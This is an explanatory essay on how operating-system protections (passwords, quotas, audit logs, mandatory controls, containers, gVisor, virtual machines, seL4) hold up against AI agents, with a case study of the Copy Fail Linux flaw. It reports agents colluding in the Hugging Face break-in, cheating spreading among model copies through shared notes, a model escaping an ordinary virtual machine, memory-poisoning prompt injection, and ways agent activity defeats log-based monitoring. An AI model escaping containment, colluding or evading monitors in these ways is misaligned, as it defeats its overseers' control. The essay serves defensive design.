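Counts of reported flaws do not show whether the total number of flaws in the kernel is falling. Tom's Hardware reports nearly 2,000 catalogued vulnerabilities per kernel release, but a high count could mean that the kernel is getting worse, or that people are looking harder and fixing more. The total falls only if developers remove flaws faster than new code and faulty patches add them, and nobody can observe it directly.

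Successive searches are also hard to compare if the searcher improves. Fikar reports that OpenAI's new model found about five times as many escalations as its July model, GPT-5.6 Sol, even though developers had been fixing the kernel in the meantime. The kernel is unlikely to have gained several hundred flaws in three months, so most of the 948 were probably there in July and the older model missed them. A better model may gain root access through some of the 776 flaws that the new one confirmed but could not exploit that way.

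A fair test would repeat the search on each new kernel release with the same model, pipeline and budget, which OpenAI or someone with access to its model could do. If the cost of a new working escalation rose from $1,280 to $12,800 after a year of repairs, the work factor would have risen tenfold for that model and pipeline. If it stayed near $1,280, the repairs, however many there were, would have made little difference to the cost of an attack.

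The overlap between independent searches offers another clue. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. The same calculation works for flaws:

estimated total = (flaws in first search × flaws in second search) / flaws in both

If two searches each find 900 flaws and 300 are the same, the estimated total is 2,700. If 800 were the same, the estimate would be only about 1,010, and each search would have found most of them. A third of OpenAI's 948 flaws were already under public discussion, so the same calculation puts the total at about three times the number of comparable flaws being discussed publicly. If that number was 500, for example, the estimate would be 1,500. The true total is probably higher, because most searchers find the same easy flaws and miss the same hard ones, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate.

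The age of newly found flaws would help too. Many of the flaws Mythos Preview found were ten or twenty years old, which suggests a large stock of old flaws that developers can eventually work through. If later searches found mainly flaws from the last few months, that stock would be running out, and the kernel's safety would depend on whether developers check new code before they release it. Such checks seem achievable, since the $1.2 million search covered the whole kernel, and checking only the changes in one release should cost much less.

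Even if the number of undiscovered kernel flaws were shrinking, Ana would not be protected until the fixes were installed on her machine. The most useful figure for her is the share of computers that still run a vulnerable kernel one day, one week and one month after a fix comes out. On July 19, OpenAI's own machine was still running a vulnerable kernel although a fix was already out.

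## Passwords, quotas, logs and accountability

Passwords belong to a group of protections that slow users down, limit what they consume or record what they did. The designers of a password system can decide how much work it takes to guess a password, though nobody can do the same for finding a flaw in the kernel. Passwords and limits depend largely on arithmetic, so they still hold when the user is an AI agent. Logs are much weaker against agents because they work best when each user has recognisable habits and something to lose.

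### A password system designed against a tireless machine

The first Unix systems kept everyone's actual password in a protected file. Morris and Thompson (1979), in *Password Security*, explained why this was a bad idea. In the early 1960s, a software error on MIT's time-sharing system swapped two files that two administrators were editing, and for a while everyone who logged in saw the whole password file printed on their terminal.

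Unix therefore began to store only a scrambled form of each password. When Ana logs in, the system scrambles what she types and compares the result with the stored version. People had tried for more than five years to reverse this kind of scrambling, with little success. An attacker could still scramble one guess after another and look for a match in the file, which the design allowed anyone to read. On a PDP-11/70, a common minicomputer, each guess took 1.25 milliseconds. Trying every password of six lower-case letters would take

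26⁶ × 0.00125 seconds ≈ 386,000 seconds ≈ 107 hours

or several weekends of computer time.

Users often chose passwords that made an attacker's search much shorter. Of 3,289 passwords that Morris and Thompson collected, 86% were very short, consisted of five or six plain letters, or appeared in a dictionary or list of names. Fifteen were a single character. A five-minute dictionary search found about a third of the passwords.

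Morris and Thompson's main remedy was to slow down the scrambling. The new version ran DES, then the US government's new encryption standard, 25 times in a row, which delayed a login by about half a second. Ana would hardly notice, but an attacker who also needed half a second per guess would need nearly five years for the same search. Chips already on sale ran DES about a thousand times faster and could have cut the search to two days, so they altered the algorithm so that those chips couldn't be used for it.

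They also combined each password with a random number, called the salt, before scrambling it, so every password had 4,096 possible scrambled forms. An attacker could no longer compare one scrambled guess with hundreds of users' entries at once, or prepare a scrambled dictionary in advance.

The designers of Unix's password system planned for an attacker that never tires. Morris and Thompson wrote that a time-sharing system "must operate in a hostile environment", and they published the algorithm and invited people to attack it. They relied on users' cooperation only in the choice of password. The program prompted users for a longer password if the first was too simple, but it did not stop them from using a spouse's name.

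Slow scrambling works as well against an agent as against any other program, because the time an attack takes depends on the number of guesses. Designers can repeat the scrambling more times as computers get faster. But the estimated search time is wrong if the secret has fewer possible values than it seems to have. One installation issued its users random-looking eight-character passwords, and trying every possibility would have taken 112 years. The program that generated them had only 32,768 possible starting values, and somebody found every password with about a minute of computer time. No harm resulted because the person "happened to be a friendly user". An agent that can read code well might spot such a mistake too.

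Most agents never need to guess a password, however. Ana's agent starts after she has logged in, with her user ID and often her saved access tokens.

### Quotas and process limits

A quota limits how much of a shared resource each user can use. For disk space, the kernel adds up the space taken by each user ID's files and blocks any write that would exceed the limit. Many systems also set a second, lower limit, which a user may exceed for a few days. Similar limits cover the number of processes a user can run and the memory a process can use.

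Early Unix had little of this beyond a cap on how many processes each user could run. Ritchie thought the cap made it unlikely that one user could stop the system, "unless users are in collusion".

These limits do not depend on a user's intentions or speed. If Ana may run 200 processes, the kernel refuses to start a 201st, whether she, a faulty program or an agent requests it. But the kernel counts by user ID, so an agent running in Ana's account draws on her allowance. A runaway agent could fill her disk quota and prevent her from saving her own work, although Ben could keep working. Giving the agent a separate account solves this.

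Accounts that act together are harder to deal with, whether or not they communicate. Administrators often promise more disk space than they have, because people rarely use their full quotas at the same time. For example, a 2,000 GB disk can serve 100 accounts with quotas of 50 GB each, as long as the average user stores less than 20 GB. But if the accounts belong to 100 copies of one agent with similar tasks, they may all download the same 30 GB dataset in the same hour and fill the disk before any of them reaches its quota. An administrator can prevent this by setting an additional limit for all the agents together.

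Quotas also do little to prevent harm that takes only a few actions. A limit of 20 emails a day would still let a misled agent send `draft` to a stranger. Rate limits have a related problem, because a useful agent may legitimately work much faster than a person. An agent allowed to delete ten files a second can delete 3,000 in five minutes, probably before anyone looks at the screen. Ritchie's method of noticing the trouble and then finding its cause would come too late to save the files unless somebody had a backup.

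### Logs and the search for unusual behaviour

An audit log records who did what and when. James P. Anderson Co.'s *Computer Security Threat Monitoring and Surveillance* (1980) describes logs that began as billing records and seldom gave security officers what they needed. It proposes recording each user's normal behaviour and reporting departures from it.

This was meant mainly to detect a masquerader, who logs in with somebody else's name and password. The computer can't distinguish this person from the account's owner, but the intruder's activity is added to the owner's, so it may show up as work at odd hours, use of unfamiliar files or an unusual amount of data. Legitimate users who misuse their own access are harder to detect, and according to the study, small abuses such as printing Snoopy calendars are impossible to find statistically. A user who has taken control of the operating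 system and can suppress the records is the hardest to detect.

One of the study's measures compares the number of logins in each hour of the day with the user's usual number:

score = (*A*₁ − *B*₁)² + (*A*₂ − *B*₂)² + … + (*A*₂₄ − *B*₂₄)²

Here *A* is the usual number for an hour and *B* is the number on the day being checked. Five real users scored 0, 8, 11, 41 and 107, and the last two would have been worth a closer look. For quantities such as session length, the study's test program reported any value more than 2.58 standard deviations from the user's average. The study also proposed reporting any session that used a new combination of files.

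Dorothy Denning's *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987) developed this approach into a general design that could examine events as they happened and did not depend on a particular type of computer. Its profiles describe how a user or group of users normally uses a file or program. Denning assumed that break-ins and misuse involve abnormal behaviour that can be detected in the records.

An agent that shares Ana's account weakens this method considerably. Like a masquerader, it adds its activity to hers, but it does so every day and with her permission. If the agent works through the night, every hour becomes normal for the account. The 1980 study noted that its out-of-hours check would detect nothing in that case.

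The agent's activity may also vary widely. If it usually starts 10 sessions between two and three in the morning but starts 40 one night, that hour alone adds 30² = 900 to the score, more than eight times the highest score among the five users. A stranger's two extra sessions would not stand out against that variation.

Agents would also cause more false alarms. If session lengths follow a normal distribution, an alarm threshold of 2.58 standard deviations from the average would flag about 1% of harmless sessions. With three sessions a day, Ana would cause about one false alarm a month. An agent with 2,000 sessions a day would cause about 20 a day, and each additional measure of behavior besides session length would add more. An administrator could raise the threshold to get fewer alarms, but would then miss more real misuse.

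A general-purpose agent may have no stable pattern of behavior to compare new activity against, because it in effect writes a new program for each request. A check for unfamiliar combinations of files would therefore raise an alarm for many new tasks. The Frontier Model Forum also warns that monitoring designed for actions started by people may not be enough for agents that run for a long time and use sub-agents.

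This doesn't apply to every agent. An agent that only enters invoices, and has its own account, may behave more regularly than any employee. For other agents, administrators can monitor the file instead of the user. *A Guide to Understanding Audit in Trusted Systems*, a US manual that accompanied the Orange Book, advised that a system should be able to record every access by a particular person, or every access to a particular object. If only Ana opens `notes`, and only twice a week, a request from her agent's account stands out however busy the agent is elsewhere. This helps most with files that few programs need to read.

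Defenders can also use AI to read the logs, as Hugging Face did with its more than 17,000 recorded events. This works only if the records are accurate, which they may not be if an intruder can edit them. Saltzer and Schroeder doubted compromise recording for this reason. The 1980 study suggested that each major component keep an independent log, so that an intruder would have to take over all of them, but noted that this makes reading the logs more work. For Ana's agent, the runtime, the kernel and the email provider could each keep a log. The runtime's would be the most detailed, but also the easiest for the agent to alter if the two share an account.

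### Accountability when the user is not a person

Logs are meant to "detect and deter" break-ins, according to *A Guide to Understanding Audit in Trusted Systems*. Lunt (1988), in *Automated Audit Trail Analysis and Intrusion Detection*, called auditing the last line of defence, because no combination of technologies can stop legitimate users from abusing their authority. An employee who knows the log will record their name may decide not to read a colleague's salary file, even if the permissions allow it.

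Deterrence depends on keeping some control over the user. Morris and Thompson thought that controlling former employees was perhaps the most important security problem, since they know the system well and are no longer under anyone's direct control. An agent can be similarly hard to deter. Its owner can stop it or take away its access, and its developer can retrain the model, but none of this punishes it the way losing a job punishes an employee. A new run normally has no memory of what happened to the last one unless somebody includes it in the text the model reads. The prospect of being found out may still affect what a model does, but an administrator can't count on that as they would with an employee.

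Responsibility therefore has to pass to a person or company that can pay damages or lose customers. This fits Saltzer and Schroeder's definition of a principal and gives owners a reason to restrict their agents, but only if someone can trace an agent's actions back to its owner. When Hugging Face announced the July break-in, it did not know whose model had carried it out.

On a single computer, whether an action can be traced to an agent depends on the identity the agent uses. Linux can record the account that originally logged in and keep that record with every program started from the session, even one that later runs as root. If Ana starts the agent from her shell, its actions and hers carry the same record. An investigator can't tell from that record whether Ana or the agent deleted a shared file, and Ana could blame the agent for something she did.

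| The agent's identity | What a log entry establishes | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's own account | Ana or one of her programs did it | Whether Ana asked for it |
| A permanent account, `ana-agent` | Her agent did it | Which task led to it |
| A new identity for each task, linked to Ana | Which task led to it | Whether this is unusual for the agent |

The third arrangement gives the best attribution, but it makes unusual behaviour harder to detect because a new identity has no history to compare against. The 1980 test program applied fixed limits but no statistical comparison to users without a history, and it deleted histories after 15 days of inactivity. A sensible compromise is to give the agent a permanent identity and issue a new credential for each task, so that the log contains both. Denning's group profiles would also allow comparison with other agents that do similar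 work.

Online services have not fully adapted to this. The Frontier Model Forum points out that OAuth and similar standards assume predictable software and a single authenticated principal, either a person or a fixed machine identity. An agent's request involves at least two parties, the agent and its owner. A 2020 extension to OAuth called Token Exchange can represent both. It distinguishes impersonation, where the service sees only Ana, from delegation, where the token also names the program acting for her. The token can also list earlier programs in a chain, such as when one agent calls another. This list helps investigators afterwards, but the standard requires services to ignore the earlier programs when deciding what to allow.

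Neither name in the token shows why the agent acted. The Forum suggests that agents might in future have to produce auditable records of their inputs, reasons and approvals. The inputs seem the most valuable of these, because if a stranger's report led the agent to delete a file, a log of commands alone would make the deletion look like Ana's decision. The agent's stated reasons are weaker evidence, since they come from the model whose conduct is in question.

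Credentials that expire quickly limit the damage if somebody steals one, and they remove access that an owner would otherwise forget to withdraw. The Forum describes granting permission for a single task and revoking it immediately afterwards, but notes that this is awkward for recurring work, such as updating a calendar every day. Expiry also protects less against a fast user than a slow one. At five requests a second, an agent can make 3,000 requests before a ten-minute credential expires.

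### The confinement problem

All of these records depend on the system detecting when one program communicates with another. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) showed how difficult that is. Suppose a customer runs somebody else's program, which Lampson called a service, on confidential data. The service needs to read the data but must not pass it to the service's owner. The customer will usually see no sign of a leak, whereas wrong results would at least be evidence for a complaint.

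Lampson divided the possible leaks into three kinds:

- Storage channels: the service writes something that another program can read, such as a file.
- Legitimate channels: the service hides information in something it has to send anyway, such as the bill for its work.
- Covert channels: the service uses something that nobody intended for communication, such as its effect on the speed of the computer.

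Complete isolation would prevent all of these leaks, but Lampson considered it impractical because a program then couldn't use operating system services. He proposed letting a confined program call only programs that are also confined or that the customer trusts. The customer would also control what goes into the remaining channels, for instance by calculating the bill in advance. If blocking a covert channel completely took too many resources, the system could limit how much information it carried.

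He also required a confined program to keep no memory between uses, because it could otherwise collect data and hand it over later. Many agents violate this rule by design, because an assistant that remembers its owner's preferences is more useful. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an attack on ChatGPT's Mac app in which text from an untrusted document or website entered the app's saved memories. The app then kept sending the user's conversations to the attacker's server. The Frontier Model Forum warns that an agent may act on false information in its memory long after the original source is gone.

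An agent's legitimate channels can also carry a lot of information. Lampson thought a restricted form of bill could reduce the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits". An ordinary email of 1,000 characters is about 8,000 bits, and its recipient can read it without decoding anything.

### Shared storage and many copies of one model

Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least common mechanism addresses the same danger by having designers make users share as little as possible. Besides the risk of leaks, they gave a second reason, quoted in Shostack + Friends Blog's *Star Wars and Least Common Mechanism* (2005). If a mechanism serves everyone, every user has to be satisfied that it is safe, which is presumably harder than satisfying one or a few. The principle is still in the US government's catalogue of security controls (myctrl.tools, *SA-8(2) Least Common Mechanism*).

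A directory that every user can write to matters more when the users are copies of one model. A hundred strangers sharing it would speak different languages, want different things and may never open one another's files. A hundred copies with the same task can use one another's notes immediately, and because they tend to approach a problem in similar ways, several may look for help in the same place. Once one copy has written down a method, the others don't have to discover it. Cheating spread this way in Vaid's experiments.

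Shared storage also undermines protections that treat each account separately. Agents that exchange notes can divide a job so that each stays within its quota and does nothing unusual by itself. Ritchie excluded this kind of collusion. The log may contain hundreds of separate user accounts, with no single account's activity explaining the result.

InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) reports that coordination let the agents that attacked Hugging Face pursue goals none of them could have achieved alone. They used public wikis as well as OpenAI's package service, according to Cross's *AI Agents Infiltrated Hugging Face Months Before Hack* (2026), so an inventory of OpenAI's own storage would not have revealed every channel. Lampson had expected that the main difficulty would be finding all the storage channels, and considered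 it fairly straightforward to block one once it was found.

The easiest precaution is to let agents read shared material without being able to change it. If 1,000 agents need the same 5 GB of software, they can share one read-only copy instead of storing 5,000 GB of separate copies, and they can't use it to leave each other messages. Each agent can write its results to a private directory, which the administrator empties before the next run. Agents could still communicate through covert channels, such as by affecting how fast another agent runs, but these are usually much slower than a shared file.

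Some agents have to work together, for example on the same piece of software, and a read-only copy is no use to them. A separate program can pass contributions between them, keep a log they can't edit, and accept only certain kinds of message. Accepting only finished code would block most conversation, but agents could still write to one another in the code's comments. An administrator who lets agents share work should therefore expect them to share other things too, and set limits for the whole group.

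## Mandatory controls, containers and virtual machines, and which of them still hold

File permissions have two weaknesses that matter for agents. An owner can relax them by mistake, and a flaw anywhere in the kernel can bypass them. Mandatory access control addresses the first. System-call filters, user-space kernels and virtual machines reduce the second, because they limit how much of the shared kernel a program can reach or give it a kernel of its own. An ordinary container gives a program a narrower view of the machine but leaves it on the shared kernel. In April 2026, researchers published Copy Fail, a Linux flaw that affected ordinary containers but not those with a separate kernel.

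### Rules that an owner can't relax

In the early 1970s, David Bell and Leonard LaPadula of MITRE turned the military's rules for classified documents into a mathematical model. Every file and process has a level, such as Confidential or Secret, and the system enforces two rules:

- A process may read only files at its own level or below.
- A process may write only to files at its own level or above.

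The second rule defeats the Trojan horse in Jordan's story about Doe and Drake, even if nobody detects it. Suppose Doe's file is Secret and Drake has only a Confidential clearance. Drake's program runs in Doe's Secret session, so it can read the file. But it can write only to files that are Secret or higher, which Drake can't read.

The same rules would help Ana. If `notes` and `draft` were private and outgoing email were public, an agent working at the private level could read both files and a stranger's report, but it couldn't email anything, however badly the report misled the agent. The rules would also stop the agent from sending the comparison to Ben, so real systems let a few trusted people or programs lower a document's level. Because the rules protect only secrecy, they allow a private process to read untrusted public text. Prompt injection could still make the comparison wrong or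 lead the agent to delete a file it is allowed to write to.

Linux offers more flexible mandatory controls. SELinux, the National Security Agency's system, puts a label on every process and object. An administrator's policy lists what processes with one label may do to objects with another, and the kernel refuses everything else. AppArmor instead gives a program a profile that lists the files and other resources it may use. Under either system, the permission bits must also allow the request. If the policy gives Ana's agent no access to `notes`, the agent can't read the file even if Ana accidentally makes it readable by everyone.

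Writing this policy for a general-purpose agent is as hard as choosing the agent's capabilities. The standard SELinux policy on most machines mainly restricts system services and leaves people's login sessions almost unrestricted, so it does little to limit an agent that Ana starts from her shell. Both systems also run inside the kernel, so a program that takes over the kernel can switch them off.

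### System-call filters and containers

Linux has more than 300 system calls, and most programs need only some of them. A filter called seccomp lets a program give up the rest. The kernel checks each call against the filter before running it, and the program's children inherit the same limits. Seccomp is most useful for keeping a program away from kernel code that may contain flaws, but it does not protect against flaws in the code behind the calls it allows. Capsicum, by contrast, limits which objects a program can use.

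A container combines several Linux features to make a group of ordinary processes look like a separate machine. Control groups limit how much memory and processor time the processes use. Namespaces control what they can see. Different namespaces give them their own set of files, list of processes and network connections. A process in the container can't open Ana's `notes` by its usual path, because that path doesn't exist in the process's view of the file system.

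All the containers on a machine make their system calls to the same kernel, so their security depends on that kernel and on the software that creates them. CNCF (2025), an industry foundation for cloud software, described flaws in runc, a program that starts containers, that could have let an attacker escape a container and control the whole machine. If the machine was managed by Kubernetes, a system that runs containers across many computers, the attacker could also have controlled every other container on that machine.

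### Giving a program another kernel

gVisor, which Google developed, puts a second kernel between a container and Linux. When a program in the container makes a system call, gVisor's own kernel, the Sentry, handles it. The Sentry is an ordinary process without hardware privilege, and it asks the real kernel for only a limited set of services. An attacker would normally have to break the Sentry first and then find a way past the real kernel.

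The Sentry has its own code for many functions, so it often lacks the flaws in Linux's version. gVisor's *Containing a Real Vulnerability* (2020) describes a flaw in how Linux handled raw network packets, which did not affect gVisor's implementation. gVisor also blocked containers from using raw packets by default, which broke some tools until an administrator allowed it.

A virtual machine goes further by running a complete guest operating system, with its own kernel, in a separate region of memory. Software called a hypervisor uses processor features to do this. A program that becomes root in the guest controls only the guest. To reach the host, it needs a flaw in the hypervisor, the processor or the virtual devices, which are programs that imitate hardware such as disks and network cards. An ordinary virtual machine has many virtual devices, and each one adds code that must handle the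 guest's requests correctly.

Firecracker, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), creates microVMs, which are minimal virtual machines with very few devices. AWS's *CVE-2026-1386* (2026) explains that Firecracker uses KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux, and that a companion program called the jailer restricts Firecracker in case someone escapes the guest. Firecracker therefore still relies on part of the host's Linux kernel, but the guest can reach much less of it.

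Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* reports a 2026 test in which a cyber-capable model escaped an ordinary virtual machine but not Firecracker, though it might have escaped Firecracker with more time. One engineer ran the test on one computer, so it can't establish how often either barrier would hold. The company recommends combining a minimal virtual machine with timely updates, few privileges, active monitoring, a time limit and a fresh environment for each run.

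Minimal virtual machines have had flaws too. The AWS bulletin from January 2026 described a jailer flaw that could let someone overwrite files on the host. An April bulletin described a flaw in an optional Firecracker feature that is off by default (AWS, 2026). According to the vulnerability database GCVE (2026), Kata Containers, which runs containers inside virtual machines, had an escape flaw involving settings that are on by default. A separate kernel leaves less code to attack, but flaws in the remaining code can still expose the host.

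### Copy Fail

Taeyang Lee, a researcher at the security company Theori, suspected that the way Linux's encryption code handles files in memory might hide flaws. Lee's colleagues wrote a short prompt based on this idea and used it to scan that part of the kernel with Xint Code, an AI tool that searches source code for flaws. Im (2026) reports in *Copy Fail* that the scan took about an hour and that the Copy Fail flaw was its most serious result. The scan also found another privilege escalation.

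The hour covers only the scan. Lee had already studied this part of the kernel and used that experience to direct the tool. OpenAI's agents later found 948 escalations without such a hint, so this kind of search no longer needs human insight, although insight may still reduce the resources it takes.

The flaw came from three changes to the kernel, in 2011, 2015 and 2017. Im judges each change reasonable by itself, but together they were unsafe, and nobody noticed for almost nine years. The flaw affected mainstream versions of Linux built since 2017. Im's team ran the same small program on Ubuntu, Amazon Linux, Red Hat Enterprise Linux and SUSE, and it gained root on all four. According to Stanescu (2026), in *Fixes available for CVE-2026-31431 (Copy Fail)*, the flaw affected every Ubuntu release before 26.04, apart from a few older kernels.

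Linux keeps copies of recently used files in memory to save time. Copy Fail let an ordinary user alter the in-memory copy of a file they were only allowed to read. The file on disk stayed the same, so a tool that checked the disk for tampering would have found nothing. Saltzer and Schroeder saw this difficulty in compromise recording.

| Setup with an unpatched host kernel | Kernel that handles the program's calls | Exposed to Copy Fail? |
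|---|---|---|
| Ordinary account, no container | The host's | Yes, the user could become root |
| Docker container with default settings before version 29.4.3 | The host's | Yes, with effects outside the container |
| Ordinary container on Google's Kubernetes service | The host's | Yes |
| Container whose rules block the affected encryption interface | The host's | No, if the rules cover every route to it |
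| gVisor | gVisor's own | No |
| Kata Containers | A separate guest kernel | No, the host and other virtual machines stayed out of reach |
| AWS Fargate, with a microVM for each pod | A separate guest kernel | No, the host and other pods stayed out of reach |

(A pod is a group of one or more containers that Kubernetes runs together.)

The results depended on whether containers and the host shared the same copies of files in memory. Namespaces give each container its own view of the files, but not its own copies. Many containers start from the same standard set of files, which the host stores once to save space. If a program in one container altered the kernel's single in-memory copy of a shared file, other containers and sometimes the host would use the altered version, even though the namespaces were working correctly. gVisor and virtual machines keep such copies in their own kernels, so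 a program inside them could not reach the host's.

A virtual machine's own kernel could still be vulnerable. AWS's *Ongoing updates on Copy.fail and variants* (2026) lists Fargate among the affected services and promises patches for it by mid-May, even though Im counts it as protected. AWS is probably describing the flaw inside a guest, while Im is describing the separation between guests. A program might become root in a guest that runs an unpatched Linux kernel, but it can't use Copy Fail to reach another customer's guest. If Ana put her agent and her private files in the same virtual machine, the separate kernel would not keep the agent away from them.

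### Why one filter was not enough

A system-call filter could in principle have protected containers by blocking the encryption interface, which most programs never use. Im lists such a filter as an effective defence. But Docker (2026), whose software runs containers on many developers' machines, found that blocking the interface was harder than it appears.

Docker's first update blocked the normal way to reach the interface. But an older system call led to the same code, and it passed its arguments in memory that the filter couldn't read, so Docker could only allow the call or block it completely. Docker blocked it, which broke networking for many 32-bit programs, including some game software. A few Docker releases are a small sample, but they show why a seemingly simple filter can be hard to apply to software people already depend on.

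The second update used AppArmor and SELinux, which check a request when the kernel is about to create the object, regardless of which system call led there. Docker could now block only the encryption interface and let the older programs work again. On a machine with neither AppArmor nor SELinux, the second route stayed open until someone patched the kernel.

This is good evidence that mandatory controls can reduce the damage from a kernel flaw if somebody knows which part of the kernel to block. It is weak evidence that they would have stopped Copy Fail in advance, because Docker's default rules allowed the interface until researchers published the flaw. The rules would probably also allow access to the next flaw if it is in a part of the kernel that nobody has thought to block.

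### Weeks without a patch

Kernel developers received the report on March 23 and added a fix to the main version of Linux on April 1. Im's article appeared on April 29. The next day, CERT-EU's *High Vulnerability in the Linux Kernel (“Copy Fail”)* (2026) warned that updates were still pending for all the major distributions and advised a temporary measure. On the day of disclosure, Ubuntu had distributed a temporary measure that turned off the affected part of the kernel.

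Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-002 Cryptographic Subsystem Privilege Escalation* (2026) records that the company initially rated the flaw as moderate and sped up its work after Im's article. Red Hat released its first fix on May 4, 33 days after the repair became public and three days after CISA added the flaw to its list of exploited flaws. During that time, machines that relied on ordinary containers were exposed unless their owners applied a temporary measure. Owners who used gVisor could wait for the patch with much less risk.

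Other flaws from that spring support the same conclusion, which makes it less likely that one flaw favoured gVisor by chance. Google Cloud's *GKE* (2026), a series of security bulletins for the company's Kubernetes service, includes five from April 30 to May 14 on Linux kernel flaws, including Copy Fail. None of these flaws affected containers running under gVisor. Google's default settings, which include a system-call filter, protected one version of the service from the flaws in two of the bulletins. The filter also blocked one of two attack routes in a third, but it did not stop Copy Fail.

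Google sells the gVisor option it recommends, so it has an interest in the comparison, but its bulletins also report where gVisor failed. In June the company disclosed flaws in containerd, the software that sets up its containers. Some of these flaws let an attacker take over the host, and gVisor gave no protection because containerd ran the vulnerable steps before gVisor started. The attacker needed permission to create containers, which an agent running inside a container wouldn't normally have, but an agent that manages a company's servers might.

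Google advises customers not to rely on ordinary containers for security, because "container breakout vulnerabilities are very common". That advice seems right for agents. A container still helps against honest mistakes, such as deleting the wrong directory, but it is a poor choice for an agent that may try to escape, because kernel escalations are now so easy to find.

### seL4 and what its proof covers

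All the barriers described so far depend on someone finding the important flaws before an attacker does. seL4 is a capability-based kernel with roughly 10,000 lines of C, a tiny fraction of the size of Linux. Its developers tried to remove this dependence by proving the code correct, and Zhao and colleagues cite it as evidence that such proofs are possible for a relatively small amount of code.

The proof starts from a specification, a precise mathematical description of what each system call may do. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved, with a computer checking every step, that the C code never does anything the specification forbids. The proof rules out whole classes of common errors, including writing past the end of a block of memory, for every possible sequence of requests. Testing can't provide this guarantee, because nobody can try every sequence.

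One set of later proofs showed that, if the system is set up correctly, a program can't change or read another's data unless its capabilities allow it. Another extended the result from the C code to the machine code that some processors run, so on those processors it doesn't depend on the compiler being correct.

This kernel comes closer than any other to Anderson's idea of a reference monitor. The part it covers also no longer depends on two of the assumptions behind time-sharing systems. An agent that makes a million attempts an hour has no better chance than a patient person, and a large budget doesn't help either, because there is no flaw to find.

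The proof has limits that matter in practice:

- It assumes that the processor and memory work as their descriptions say, and real processors have had security flaws.
- It takes some start-up and low-level machine code on trust.
- It does not cover all timing channels, through which one program can learn about another from how long things take.
- It applies to particular versions of the kernel on particular hardware.
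- It says nothing about whether the programs above the kernel are correct, or whether an administrator gave them sensible capabilities.

The last limit is the most serious for Ana. seL4 does not come with the compilers, browsers and other tools that a coding agent needs, so she would probably run Linux in a virtual machine on top of it. A flaw in Linux could still give the agent everything in that virtual machine, but seL4 would keep the agent out of the rest of the computer, as long as the software connecting the two was also correct.

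### What coding agents use by default

Companies that sell agents use several of these barriers. According to Willison (2026), Claude.ai uses gVisor to isolate the code Claude runs there, while Claude Cowork, an agent for office tasks, uses a full virtual machine on the owner's computer. When Claude Code runs locally on macOS, it uses Seatbelt, the operating system's built-in tool for restricting a program. On Linux, it uses bubblewrap, a small tool that sets up namespaces.

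Claude Code originally relied on its user to approve its actions, asking by default before it changed a file or ran most commands, according to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025). In October 2025 the company added an optional sandbox. Inside it, commands can change files only in the current working directory and can connect only to approved websites, through a proxy outside the sandbox. Claude Code asks the user before letting a command exceed these limits.

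Anthropic considers both limits necessary. If the agent had free use of the network, it could send out any secret it could read. If it could change any file, it could alter the settings that restrict its network access. According to Anthropic's documentation, the operating system applies the limits to every program a command starts, which closes the gap Li and colleagues found between coding agents' file tools and the shell. However, the limit on files outside the working directory mainly restricts changes, so Ana should check whether the agent can still read `notes` and forbid that separately if it can.

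OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, runs in a sandbox by default and can ask the user for more access when it needs it. Commands have no network access unless the user enables it. On macOS and Linux, Codex can use the system's built-in controls, but OpenAI found no suitable equivalent in Windows and had to build a sandbox for it. The user can turn off both the sandbox and the approval prompts with a setting whose name includes the word "danger".

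According to Anthropic figures reported by InfoQ (2026), users approved about 93% of Claude Code's requests, and the sandbox reduced the number of prompts by 84%. With the same reduction, Ana would see about 154 prompts a day instead of the 960 in the earlier example. At five seconds each, answering them would take 13 minutes instead of 80.

An approval rate of 93% does not prove that people were careless, since most of a coding agent's requests are probably reasonable. Showing carelessness would require knowing what share of the harmful requests they approved. But a person who has just approved thirteen requests has little reason to expect the fourteenth to be different. The 84% figure measures how much less often the software interrupts people, not how many attacks the sandbox prevents.

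General-purpose agents are further behind. Pirch and colleagues studied four runtimes and rated only NemoClaw's sandboxing as complete. IronClaw's sandboxes don't cover the tools it reaches through the Model Context Protocol, so an agent can use those tools to bypass the sandboxes' restrictions.

Seatbelt and bubblewrap run on the owner's kernel, so a suitable kernel flaw can defeat them. That risk is probably acceptable for a coding agent whose main problems are mistakes and the occasional misleading file, because the sandbox is quick and works with the developer's usual tools. It is much less acceptable for an agent with strong hacking skills and a task that it can't complete by permitted means. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* says that Claude now routinely gets enough access to take down an internal service, which the company would have rejected a year earlier. With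 that access, each failure can do more damage, though failures may have become rarer.

Like capabilities and privilege separation, these barriers don't prevent an agent from misusing the access it needs. If Ana approves a website where anyone can post, her agent can publish `draft` there even if the virtual machine it runs in has no flaws.

| Barrier | Assumption about users it needs | Evidence for | Evidence against | Standing in late 2026 |
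|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory access control (SELinux, AppArmor) | Whoever writes the policy understands it; kernel flaws are costly to find and use | Docker's added rules closed both routes to Copy Fail | The default rules had left them open; a kernel takeover can switch the controls off | Useful extra limit, but not sufficient alone |
| System-call filters | Flaws behind the permitted calls are costly | Google's default settings stopped the kernel flaws in two of five bulletins and part of a third | Default filters allowed Copy Fail; Docker's first repair broke older programs | Cheap and worth having, with gaps |
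| Ordinary containers | Most users cooperate; flaws in the shared kernel are costly | They hide the owner's files and limit accidents | Copy Fail crossed them; runc and containerd had flaws of their own | No longer adequate against a skilled, uncooperative agent |
| gVisor | Flaws in its smaller kernel and in the container software are costly | None of the kernel flaws in Google's five bulletins affected it | The containerd flaws in June bypassed it | Has held well against Linux kernel flaws |
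| Ordinary virtual machines | Flaws in the hypervisor and virtual devices are costly | A separate kernel kept Copy Fail away from the host | One did not contain a model in Trail of Bits' test; Kata had an escape flaw | Better than a container, but doubtful against the most capable agents |
| Minimal virtual machines (Firecracker) | Flaws in a much smaller amount of code are costly | Firecracker contained the model in the same test | That was a single test; AWS disclosed two flaws in 2026 | The best supported of the practical choices |
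| seL4 | Whoever sets it up understands the access they grant | A computer-checked proof covers the kernel's C code | The proof leaves out hardware faults, some timing channels and the software above the kernel | Strongest guarantee, but hard to use for ordinary agent work |
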